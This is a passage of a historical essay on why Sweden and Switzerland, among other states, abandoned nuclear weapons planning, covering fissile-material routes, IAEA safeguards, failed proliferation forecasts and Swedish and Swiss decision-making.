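# States that gave up nuclear weapons programs despite rivals, and what their example suggests for AI

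## What building a nuclear weapon takes, and why its spread was expected

Sweden, Switzerland, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil each worked toward nuclear weapons, or toward the ability to build them, in the decades after 1945, but all five stopped. Only South Africa built weapons, and it later dismantled them. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, founded a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material.

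The bomb has not spread to most of the countries rich and skilled enough to build one, although for two decades after Hiroshima most people who studied the matter expected it to reach nearly all of them. Carl Robichaud, who helps run the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, observed in the magazine Asterisk that almost every other invention of the 1940s, from the jet engine to the electronic computer, has spread around the world. He draws lessons for AI from the bomb's failure to spread as widely. The forecasters' reasoning was still sensible, and it began with what a bomb requires.

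### The two routes to fissile material

A nuclear weapons program is organised state work aimed at building nuclear weapons. It needs engineers, money and some means of delivery, which many states have. Every nuclear weapon also needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which few states have. There are two ways to get it.

One is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely U-238. Only about 0.7% is U-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. The two isotopes are chemically alike, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Most power reactors run on uranium with a few percent U-235. At 20%, uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90%.

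Most of the enrichment work comes in the early steps, which those percentages don't show. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of U-235. If none of those are lost, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, a typical reactor grade, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore already learned to do most of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon.

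The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. When U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some. The plutonium is in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and a state must separate it chemically in a reprocessing plant before using it in a weapon.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235. The figures include an allowance for material lost in processing, and inspectors use them for planning. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake them for the minimum a bomb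 needs.

A second set of figures in the same glossary shows why the material is the bottleneck. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn various starting materials into metal weapon components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The conversion would take seven to ten days from plutonium or HEU metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from natural or low-enriched uranium. Few states would meet that assumption, but once a prepared state holds separated plutonium or HEU, outsiders have days or weeks to react.

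### How a civilian industry shortens the distance

Both routes pass through plants that a country may want for electricity or research. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a panel advising the US government, described peaceful and military atomic work as "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. The panel reasoned that if nations kept their own enrichment plants and reactors and only promised not to make bombs, each would have to rely on the others' word, and suspicion would give each a motive to start secret work. It thought inspectors could not solve this problem, because a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, they would always lag behind the technology, and their presence would be a constant offense to the host country. The panel concluded that inspection could help only if nations gave up the dangerous activities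 themselves. Nations made no such arrangement, and their nuclear industries grew.

By 1963 US intelligence analysts could describe the plutonium route as "a well marked trail" whose early stages looked almost the same as peaceful work. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), an estimate that drew on all the main US intelligence agencies, put the price of a minimal program, one or two small weapons a year, at $140–180 million up to the first test and $20–30 million a year after that. An industrial country could afford a program of that size. A program making fifteen to thirty weapons a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test, and advanced missiles with warheads to fit them would cost far more still.

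India was the analysts' clearest example of what this could mean. It had a research reactor able to make plutonium for about one or two weapons a year, and it was building a separation plant. The reactor ran on heavy water that the United States had supplied with inspection conditions attached. India was about to produce its own heavy water, and the conditions would lapse once it replaced the American supply. The CIA did not think that India had decided to build a nuclear device, but it thought India would be free of outside controls in about two years and could have a first device two or three years later.

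Such a position is usually called nuclear hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a bomb within reach without deciding to build one. The political scientist Ariel Levite treats it as a distinct national strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. Robichaud, in Asterisk, counts about two dozen countries that keep some of this capacity today. Hedging makes the cases hard to interpret, because a state that has ended its weapons program can own the same nuclear facilities as one that is keeping the option open.

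### Safeguards and the treaty bargain

Governments responded to this ambiguity with safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a plant keeps records of its material, the state reports the totals, and inspectors compare the records with what they count and measure. Inspectors have to expect tricks, and the IAEA's list of them includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection.

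Since 1970 most safeguards have been based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not transfer them or help others make them. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

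The bargain has gaps that matter for the five countries. Members may enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection, so hedging is legal. States could also stay out, and for years Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did. Inspectors at first looked mainly at what a state had declared, so they could check whether a declaration was accurate much better than whether it was complete. After the discovery of a secret Iraqi program in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it wider information and access to look for undeclared activity. The model text dates from 1997. All five countries had stopped by then, so anyone trying to verify their restraint at the time had weaker tools.

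### The forecasts and what happened

American analysts at first expected nuclear weapons to spread more slowly than they did. In August 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one five days after the report went out. Yusuf (2009) surveyed the forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* and found that an overwhelming majority of the classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 treated further spread as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. This was doubtful even then, because Canada had no interest in making them, and two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that it had been able to since 1957.

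In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research body, produced the most systematic study of the period. It judged countries largely on their means, scoring their technical and industrial strength, and concluded that twelve could each make a few plutonium weapons within five years. Sweden and Switzerland were among the twelve. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were listed lower, as countries with the skills but without the money.

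In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states, including Sweden and South Africa, might have the bomb within a decade. A month later Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Later accounts, including Yusuf's, often turn this into a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Kennedy's totals included the existing four, and he said this might happen "unless we are successful", referring to the talks on a nuclear test ban.

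The CIA's intelligence estimate of June 1963 was less alarming. It also listed eight capable countries, with Canada and Italy instead of McNamara's Australia and South Africa, but the CIA judged that only China had started a weapons program and that Israel would probably try. It wrote that only time and "self-imposed restraints" stood in the way of the other six.

| Country | CIA estimate in 1963: time from decision to first test | What followed |
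|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | No weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Built a bomb in secret in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | No weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Tested a device in 1974, declared itself armed in 1998 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | No weapons |
| China | Already at work; test possible in 1964 | Tested in 1964 |

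Technical readiness is a poor predictor of the outcomes in the right-hand column. Canada was closest to being able to build a weapon but never tried to build one. Israel and Sweden had the same estimate, but Israel went on to build weapons while Sweden gave up its program.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). That is still one fewer than the ten nuclear powers Kennedy feared there would be by 1970. South Africa, which disarmed, brings the number of states that have ever had them to ten (Whitlark and Mehta, *Hedging Our Bets*, 2019). In 1975, after India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Only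 two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, did so, as did North Korea, which was not on the list.

The danger may still have been real. Yusuf notes that every country that got the bomb had appeared on somebody's list of suspects; the forecasters were wrong about how many would get it and when. He attributes the early errors partly to forecasters treating technology, rather than intent, as what drives a state to build a bomb. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, goes further and argues that American experts and officials shared a single picture of nuclear history, which limited the policies they could imagine.

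Another explanation is that the warnings did not come true because governments acted on them. President Johnson's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought that a major American effort had a good chance of halting or slowing the spread, and such an effort followed, with alliance guarantees, export controls and the NPT. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives most of the credit to the political climate that the United States created. Robichaud, in Asterisk, puts more emphasis on the states themselves, most of which considered the benefits and drawbacks and decided against nuclear weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since American pressure was one of the things those states considered. But finding out how much each factor mattered to any one government requires looking at particular decisions, not just counting nuclear-armed states.

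### Five questions for each country

How much a state gives up depends on how far its program got. A government that shelves a study gives up much less than one that dismantles finished weapons. When a program stops early, it may be hard to tell whether the state has given up on nuclear weapons or is keeping the option to build them later.

Who was the rival, and was the rival armed? Restraint costs more when the other side already has the bomb.

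The decision to give up a nuclear weapons program could come from a head of government acting alone, a cabinet, a parliament or a public that would not pay for it, and who made it affects how easily a successor could reverse it.

In place of the bomb, a state may rely on stronger conventional forces, a treaty, better relations with its rival, or extended deterrence, which is a nuclear-armed state's promise, explicit or assumed, to protect it.

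Some countries let outsiders check by opening their plants and records, some did so only years afterwards, and for others the evidence came from archives, too late to reassure anyone.

The phrase "despite a rival" covers quite different situations. Sweden lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, a nuclear-armed superpower that would keep its arsenal whatever Sweden did, so Swedish restraint was one-sided. Switzerland lay between two nuclear-armed blocs and could not have bargained with either over a bomb of its own. South Africa had enemies but no nuclear-armed rival anywhere near its borders, so its disarmament left no neighbour with a nuclear advantage. Among these cases, only Argentina and Brazil were rivals that stopped by agreement. Each watched the other's program and could make its own restraint depend on what it saw, but neither had a weapon to give up.

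## Sweden's bomb plans and why they were dropped

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, the Swedish military command asked FOA, the national defence research institute founded four months earlier, what was known about the atomic bomb. Over the next two decades, FOA helped plan an arsenal of about 100 nuclear weapons. Sweden never decided to build them, and it signed the NPT in 1968.

Much of the public record exists because Sweden's nuclear regulator wanted to convince the IAEA that the work was over. When Sweden signed the Additional Protocol in 1998, the regulator had the historian Thomas Jonter go through the files. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) draws mainly on FOA's archive. Some documents remained secret, but Jonter believed he had seen everything relevant.

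### Reactors for power and plutonium

FOA's main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself against a nuclear attack, but from the start its scientists also looked into building a bomb. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran the chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and take plutonium for bombs as a by-product. This reversed the approach of the United States, which had made plutonium for bombs and gained civilian nuclear energy as a by-product.

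AB Atomenergi, a company four-sevenths owned by the state, took over the civilian side in 1947. According to Jonter's later report on the company, FOA would design the weapon and study its effects, while Atomenergi would investigate how to make weapons-grade plutonium, find heavy water, manufacture reactor fuel and build a reprocessing plant.

Atomenergi followed what became known as the Swedish line, which meant heavy-water reactors running on Swedish uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction in it. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a country that uses it does not need to enrich its uranium. Swedish planners thought an enrichment plant too expensive and difficult, and they did not expect the United States to sell them enriched fuel. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade uranium ore. Using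 them would protect the country against interruptions in supply and keep foreign inspectors away, since countries that sold uranium or heavy water often insisted on checking that nobody used it for weapons.

In 1956, parliament adopted a plan for five or six reactors. Ågesta, south of Stockholm, started up in 1963 and heated a suburb. Marviken, near Norrköping, was to be a much larger power station.

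A power reactor can be a poor source of plutonium for weapons. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it, which can set off a weapon too early. FOA wanted plutonium with no more than 2% of this isotope. To get plutonium that pure, an operator has to change the fuel often, preferably without shutting the reactor down, and Ågesta had no equipment for refuelling it while it ran. In January 1958 Atomenergi itself advised that a reactor built only to make weapons plutonium would be cheaper and technically simpler than one that served both purposes. Ljunggren's idea remained attractive despite this serious weakness because it let Sweden use its few nuclear specialists for both jobs.

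FOA's estimates of the weapon's size fell as it learned more. In 1950 Torsten Magnusson, the head of its physics department, thought a bomb probably contained 15 to 30 kg of plutonium. In 1955, after the United States had released new data at a conference in Geneva, he put the figure at 6 kg and the weight of the whole weapon at about 100 kg. Aircraft, missiles or torpedoes could carry it. In 1962 a military study group worked out the most detailed plan, for 100 such tactical weapons. The estimated cost was 1.1 to 2 billion Swedish crowns, depending on the reactor and the delivery system.

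### Protection research

Only a small circle knew of the plans until 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for nuclear weapons, mainly for use against an invasion. By 1958 FOA thought it knew enough for parliament to decide, and it had drawn up a "device program" in case parliament said yes and a "protection program" in case it said no.

The two programs were close in size. The device program needed 395 people and about 120 million crowns, and the protection program needed 283 people and 100 million. Even the protection program included making plutonium, though not weapons-grade. In July 1958 parliament approved the protection program and ruled out research aimed directly at weapon design.

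Protection research had a real purpose, because an army that expects a nuclear attack needs to know how powerful the enemy's weapons are and what can carry them. But the same knowledge helps in designing a bomb. A Social Democratic party committee acknowledged in 1959 that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and weapons research, and it wanted the government to settle doubtful cases.

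In May 1960 the government forbade FOA to do research directed at producing "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons". But that spring and summer, Atomenergi delivered the studies FOA had ordered of a Swedish plutonium factory, including costs and staffing. FOA also helped the aircraft maker SAAB with data for a nuclear missile, and told the head of the army that a 15 cm gun could fire a 40 kg nuclear shell.

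Swedes have argued about whether this broke the rules since 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson alleged in the magazine *Ny Teknik* that a few ministers, officers and researchers had deceived parliament and the public. Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer at the defence ministry, investigated for the government and concluded in 1987 that FOA had always stayed within its limits. Jonter finds that FOA exceeded these limits a few times between 1958 and 1962, most clearly with the plutonium studies, because it is hard to see why protection would require cost estimates for a plutonium factory. But he rejects the charge that anyone deceived parliament, whose defence committee had the right to read the secret papers.

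The ban also had a loophole, because it applied to FOA but not to the Supreme Commander, who could order a study of weapons production and have FOA supply the figures. From the budget year 1962/63, the government left the ban out of its instructions. Jonter thinks ministers wanted wider research but did not dare ask parliament for it while opposition was growing. His reading is stronger than Forssberg's, because Forssberg never explained in detail how the plutonium studies fitted the wording of the ban. In a later article, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), Jonter says protection research was, for practical purposes, a cover for continued preparations.

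### How close Sweden came

Larsson also claimed that by 1965 Sweden was only six months from its first weapon. The estimates Swedish planners made at the time, which Jonter found in the files, were much longer.

| Year | Expected time to a Swedish weapon |
|---|---|
| 1948 | About eight years, probably longer |
| 1955 | Eight to ten years, perhaps two fewer at a faster pace |
| 1958 | Prototype in 1966, if parliament agreed by July 1959 |
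| 1962 | First weapon in 1972, or a few years earlier if Sweden bought heavy water at once |
| 1965 | Five and a half years from decision to production |

Some of these estimates refer to a prototype and others to regular production. Still, after twenty years of work the planners were more than five years from production. They knew far more about weapon design than in 1948, but they had tied the plutonium supply to the civilian reactors, which were running late.

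Above all, Sweden lacked a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium. A military working party estimated in 1961 that one would take four years to build. Atomenergi bought land for a plant at Sannäs, on the west coast, but never built it. Sweden also lacked enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. FOA's 1955 design called for 6 kg of plutonium in each weapon, but in all its years of research FOA handled only about 0.7 kg, borrowed from abroad.

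Six months would therefore have been plausible only if Sweden already had weapons-grade plutonium. Jonter himself counts Sweden in 1965 among the states that could have made a first weapon within two years, a category he takes from the political scientist Stephen Meyer, but this seems generous. Meyer's category requires an enrichment plant, or a plutonium-producing reactor together with a reprocessing plant or at least a "hot cell", a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Sweden could perhaps have separated a little plutonium in a laboratory, but not enough for the arsenal it had planned.

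*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) uses the looser phrase "within a few years", which fits the evidence better. A hurried first device might have taken less than the five and a half years that the planners allowed for a full program. The publisher of Jonter's 2016 book advertises it by saying that Sweden was "very close to putting a bomb together", which is true of the design work but not of the plutonium.

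The CIA's 1963 estimate of two to three years to a first test was also much shorter than the Swedish military's estimate of about seven years to reach production. Part of the difference is that preparing a single test takes less time than reaching regular production. But the CIA could also see Sweden's reactors and scientists more easily than the delays in its plans.

FOA's design work was organised, paid for by the state and aimed at a weapon, although the political leaders who funded it were hedging. Jonter argued in 2001 that Sweden never had a nuclear weapons program because no government decided to build a weapon, but that is a narrow definition of a program.

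### Erlander's postponement

Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured a Swedish bomb. He had studied physics at university and followed nuclear research closely. By 1955 the Conservatives wanted nuclear weapons and the Liberals leaned towards them, but leading Social Democrats were divided. The party's women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb.

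According to Jonter, the party board met in February 1956 to discuss the bomb, and Erlander asked it to wait. He argued that Sweden's knowledge of the technology was not yet advanced enough to require a decision, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson said her federation would publicly oppose the bomb. She and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, left the meeting in protest, but the board agreed to put off the decision until 1958.

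This became the policy of "freedom of action", under which Sweden would not build a bomb but would keep the ability to decide on one later. Both sides could accept it because each expected to gain from the delay, supporters by continuing the technical preparations and opponents by campaigning. In 1958 the government postponed the decision again, and the party committee of 1959 recommended waiting until at least the mid-1960s.

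The opponents made better use of the time. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign, and labour unions, churches and temperance groups also came out against the bomb. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. The polls that Jonter cites show a large change:

| Poll | For a Swedish bomb | Against | Unsure |
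|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |

The threat of a party split explains the first postponement better than public opinion can, because in 1957 slightly more people supported the bomb than opposed it. By 1965, though, more than two thirds of the public opposed it. Ministers had helped to change opinion. Östen Undén, the foreign minister, pressed for disarmament at the United Nations, where Sweden proposed a pause in nuclear testing in January 1957, and Jonter thinks that he greatly influenced opinion at home. Erlander began to have doubts in 1957, and in 1961 he told Undén that he now thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

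### Cheap American fuel

While the politicians waited, the Swedish line was becoming harder to justify economically. Under a 1956 agreement, the United States sold Sweden enriched uranium and heavy water for research, and Sweden promised not to use them for weapons. At the end of the 1950s the Americans cut their uranium prices sharply. A 1959 Swedish investigation found that domestic uranium would cost 70% more than American imports. Most of its experts still wanted a uranium plant at Ranstad for self-sufficiency, and Atomenergi built one to produce 120 tonnes a year, but it produced about 213 tonnes in total.

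Cheap enriched fuel made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, attractive to buy. A Swedish power company ordered the country's first in 1965. In 1966 the United States guaranteed fuel for six reactors for thirty years, and in return Sweden pledged to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes. Atomenergi had meanwhile ordered enriched uranium from Britain for Marviken and imported American heavy water.

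Each of these purchases came with conditions that closed another part of the industry to military use. Swedish planners understood this well and noted that Marviken could later switch to Swedish uranium, but that the switch would be expensive, slow and almost impossible to hide.

The United States may have intended this. In 1963 Jan Rydberg, a FOA chemist, told Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that Swedes suspected a political motive for the price cuts. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb. The US National Security Council had decided in 1960 to try to keep Sweden from acquiring one. In 2001 Jonter wrote that the price cuts were "presumably" part of this policy, and by 2019 he presented this as fact. However, the cuts had begun before the 1960 decision and were not aimed only at Sweden, so the United States may also have wanted to sell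 fuel and reactors.

Technical problems, as well as cheap fuel, hurt the Swedish line. Jonter's report on Atomenergi describes safety problems at Marviken, whose designers wanted to heat the steam to unusually high temperatures inside the reactor. Atomenergi abandoned the station in 1970 without ever running it. Even without American competition, the military might have waited a long time for its plutonium.

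### The military's change of mind

Cost is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The 1962 study group calculated that 100 weapons would take about 5% of the defence budget if Sweden bought them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7% if it spread the work from 1965 to 1980. It thought the armed forces could afford this without significant cuts elsewhere.

But the army and navy expected most of the money to go to the air force, and the air force worried that nuclear weapons would take money from its new fighter aircraft. Jonter thinks this rivalry helped break up a firm military consensus. The Kennedy administration was also moving away from answering an attack with immediate massive nuclear strikes, and Swedish officers began to reconsider how useful a few tactical weapons would be. In 1965 the Supreme Commander described the bomb as a political question and asked only for money to continue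 research.

Swedish officers may also have believed that American nuclear weapons already protected them. In 1960 the National Security Council stated that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be ready to help as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this policy, but he thinks the military command noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the US nuclear umbrella now covered Sweden. In his view, this belief made it easier for both the officers and the Conservatives to give up the bomb.

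Wennstrom, writing in *The Spectator*, goes further and describes "an American promise of a nuclear security guarantee". Jonter's archival work does not support this. He describes an American intention and a Swedish guess about it, and he is cautious even about the guess. The United States had more direct influence through military supplies. It let Sweden buy and manufacture American missile systems, and Sweden's dependence on them gave it good reason not to defy Washington over a bomb.

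### How the option lapsed

For years freedom of action was easy to maintain. As long as Atomenergi was building heavy-water reactors, extracting uranium and planning a reprocessing plant for civilian reasons, the government could put off its decision and the country would still move slowly towards a bomb.

By 1965 the civilian planners had stopped taking military needs into account, so the military would have to pay for its own preparations. Its leaders wanted to store heavy water and uranium oxide and start planning the plants, at a cost of about 50 million crowns. They argued that freedom of action meant little without these steps. FOA drew up matching research plans and asked for 6 million crowns. In the 1966 budget the government rejected the plans and granted 3 million for other defence research, and parliament agreed.

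Jonter dates the practical end of the plans to this budget, two years before Sweden signed the NPT. Building a bomb would have required a series of decisions to proceed over many years, but a government could stop by refusing the next request for money, without anyone proposing to give up the bomb. A policy of postponement that looked neutral in 1956 therefore favoured the bomb's opponents in the long run.

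The order of events also helps show what each cause contributed. Sweden waited in 1956 and 1958, when FOA was optimistic and the public was undecided, because Erlander's party was split. By 1965, American fuel had made it expensive to keep the option open. Voters were by then hostile and the officers had lost much of their enthusiasm, so the government could refuse the bomb with little opposition.

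In 1968 parliament passed a defence bill stating that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT on 19 August of that year and ratified it in January 1970. By 1972 FOA had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. Many of its researchers went on to work on disarmament, a field in which the diplomat Alva Myrdal was making Sweden well known.

Outsiders could check only part of this at the time. American inspectors made sure that Sweden did not use US-supplied material for weapons, and a 1972 agreement brought in the IAEA, whose safeguards were fully in place by 1975. The inspections could show where the nuclear material was but revealed little about FOA's earlier design work. The public learned the details only from Larsson's articles, Forssberg's inquiry and Jonter's reports, long after they could have reassured or alarmed a rival.

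### Back under a nuclear umbrella

Swedish officers had once had to guess whether their country would be protected, but when Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, it gained a treaty commitment from an alliance with three nuclear-armed members.

Since then Sweden has moved closer to its allies' nuclear forces. On 31 August 2026 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson hosted French President Emmanuel Macron for a signing ceremony, which the government announced as a deepening of defence cooperation (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige och Frankrike fördjupar försvarssamarbetet*, 2026). In October Sweden sent Gripen fighters and personnel to Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026).

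The following month, from 16 to 18 November, Rafale fighters and a tanker from France's Strategic Air Forces trained with Swedish Gripens in northern Sweden. *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reported that it was the two countries' first exercise under "forward deterrence", an initiative Macron had proposed. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' press release, *Excalibur*, the exercise involved no nuclear weapons and was not directed at any country.

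Doubt about the United States is one reason for such cooperation in Europe. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to work more closely on their nuclear forces, partly because they were unsure of their American ally, according to CNA's *British jets join French nuclear exercise for first time, France says* (2026). Ties with France likewise give Sweden some protection if American support proves unreliable.

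Some commentators have gone further and raised the idea of a Swedish bomb, or one shared by the Nordic countries. Wennstrom points out that the NPT lets a member withdraw if it judges that its "supreme interests" are in danger. He thinks Sweden could then draw on its nuclear expertise, uranium and old blueprints. In his view, the main hurdle is that Sweden has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so sixty years later it still lacks a way to obtain fissile material. Building such a plant in secret would be harder now that the Additional Protocol applies.

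Sweden's assumption that the United States would protect it may have helped persuade it to forgo nuclear weapons. As that protection came to look less certain, the government turned to France for additional support, and it has so far stayed in the NPT. This suggests that a state whose restraint depends on another country's weapons may look for a second protector before it considers building its own. Sweden could do so because France was willing, and a state without such an alternative might choose differently.

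Sweden gave up its bomb plans unilaterally, but many of the people who chose to do so probably did not believe that they were leaving Soviet nuclear weapons unanswered. This limits what the Swedish case can prove about restraint towards an armed rival.

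## Switzerland's 43 years of planning without a bomb

Switzerland, like Sweden, was a neutral industrial country that feared a Soviet attack. Its government went further in public than Sweden's ever did, declaring in 1958 that the Swiss army should have nuclear weapons. The practical work always lagged behind that aim, and from 1964 only a few people did it full-time. Yet planning continued from 1945 until 1988, nineteen years after Switzerland signed the NPT.

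*Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996) is the main official account. It follows the planning to its end, using internal files that Kaspar Villiger, then the Swiss president, had the general staff collect in the 1990s. Stussi-Lauterburg was a military historian in the federal administration and writes warmly of some of the planners, so his dates and figures are more reliable than his praise of them.

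### A secret mandate and a stock of uranium

In November 1945 the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss cabinet, set up a Study Commission for Atomic Energy. It had secret instructions to find out whether Switzerland could develop an atomic bomb, according to *Das Kraftwerk und die Bombe*, a paper from Austria's climate ministry (BMK). The physicist Paul Scherrer, who had good contacts with the Americans from the war, became the leading figure in Swiss nuclear research. It is still unclear how much military work he did.

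In 1946 the Federal Council asked parliament for money for nuclear research. Karl Kobelt, the defence minister, stressed its military importance but said nobody was planning a Swiss bomb. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this "a rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions, and thinks telling the truth would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad.

The state also acquired uranium. In 1958 Alfred Schaller, a member of parliament, wrote in a popular magazine that Switzerland had bought ten tonnes of natural uranium from Belgium, refined in England, and that tonnes of it were stored at a gunpowder factory in Wimmis. This was a small reserve, containing about 70 kg of U-235, which is less than three of the IAEA's significant quantities, and an enrichment plant could not have extracted all of it.

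### The army's case for nuclear weapons

The work seems to have slowed by about 1955. Then Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, and on 29 March 1957 a new study commission met under Louis de Montmollin, the chief of the general staff. Its members were officers, the foreign ministry's chief lawyer and the director of Reaktor AG, a company that ran research reactors. Montmollin declared the commission's work secret and forbade members to discuss it with anyone he had not approved.

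Most of the senior officers saw the bomb as a battlefield weapon against an invading army, which could mean using it in Switzerland. The Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019) reports Montmollin's argument that the army must sometimes do so even if civilians suffered considerable harm. Etienne Primault, the air force commander, saw the bomb as a deterrent. He said in November 1957 that Switzerland could drop atomic bombs on Moscow with an aircraft like the French Mirage. The Independent, citing documents published in the Swiss press, reported that officers at a defence commission meeting that year also feared Switzerland would be "the number one target for the Russians" without the bomb.

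On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council announced that the army needed the most effective weapons available, and that "this includes nuclear weapons". It told the defence ministry to keep studying the matter and submit a proposal.

In private the government was more cautious. That October Rudolf Bindschedler, the foreign ministry lawyer on Montmollin's commission, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would arm itself only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep nuclear weapons to themselves. France ended their monopoly in February 1960. A month later the new chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, asked permission to seek offers of nuclear weapons from all three older nuclear powers and to propose joint trials to France and Sweden. The Federal Council refused and banned such approaches without its consent.

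Bindschedler's condition was now met, but nothing had changed. The government seems to have worried more about whether West Germany would get the bomb than about how many countries had it. Stussi-Lauterburg thinks that uncertainty about West Germany slowed the Swiss decision considerably.

### Voters refuse to rule it out

Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional change, which passes only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it. Opponents of the bomb used this right in 1959 to propose a ban on making, importing, storing or using nuclear weapons. The Social Democrats then proposed the milder step of requiring a referendum on any decision to acquire them.

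On 1 April 1962, 65.2% of voters and 18 of the 22 cantons rejected the proposed ban on nuclear weapons. In May 1963, 62.2% of voters rejected the Social Democrats' proposal. Only men could vote in federal referendums at the time, whereas in Sweden a women's organisation had led the opposition to the bomb.

The government had not asked anyone to approve a bomb. In 1961 it said it had taken no decision and none was imminent, because no supplier was offering weapons on terms compatible with Swiss sovereignty and neutrality. It opposed the second proposal, arguing that voters could not judge the matter properly. Keeping the details secret might lead voters to decide wrongly out of ignorance, while publishing them might lead a foreign supplier to refuse delivery or let an enemy learn how the weapons worked.

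Military planners nevertheless took the first result as encouragement, and Stussi-Lauterburg says a phase of intensive work began with it. Switzerland joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but the treaty still allowed underground tests. In April 1964 Eugen Studer, the general staff's head of planning, signed a paper on testing weapons in Swiss caverns. The army would have had to seal off everything within two or three kilometres of a test.

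### Fifty bombs, then four hundred

The most important study was a 58-page report of November 1963 on how Switzerland could make its own weapons. Cost estimates and shopping lists came with it or followed:

| Date | Plan | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Weapons from enriched uranium | 720 million francs over 35 years |
| 1963 | Weapons from plutonium | 2,100 million francs over 27 years |
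| 1964 | First stage: 50 bombs of 60–100 kilotons for Mirage aircraft | Not stated |
| 1968 | 400 warheads within 15 years, for aircraft and missiles | 100–175 million francs a year |

Each bomb in the 1964 plan would have been at least four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Some proposals were larger. According to The Independent, the chief of staff secretly recommended more than 500 warheads in 1963, and one option included 30 one-megaton bombs for retaliation.

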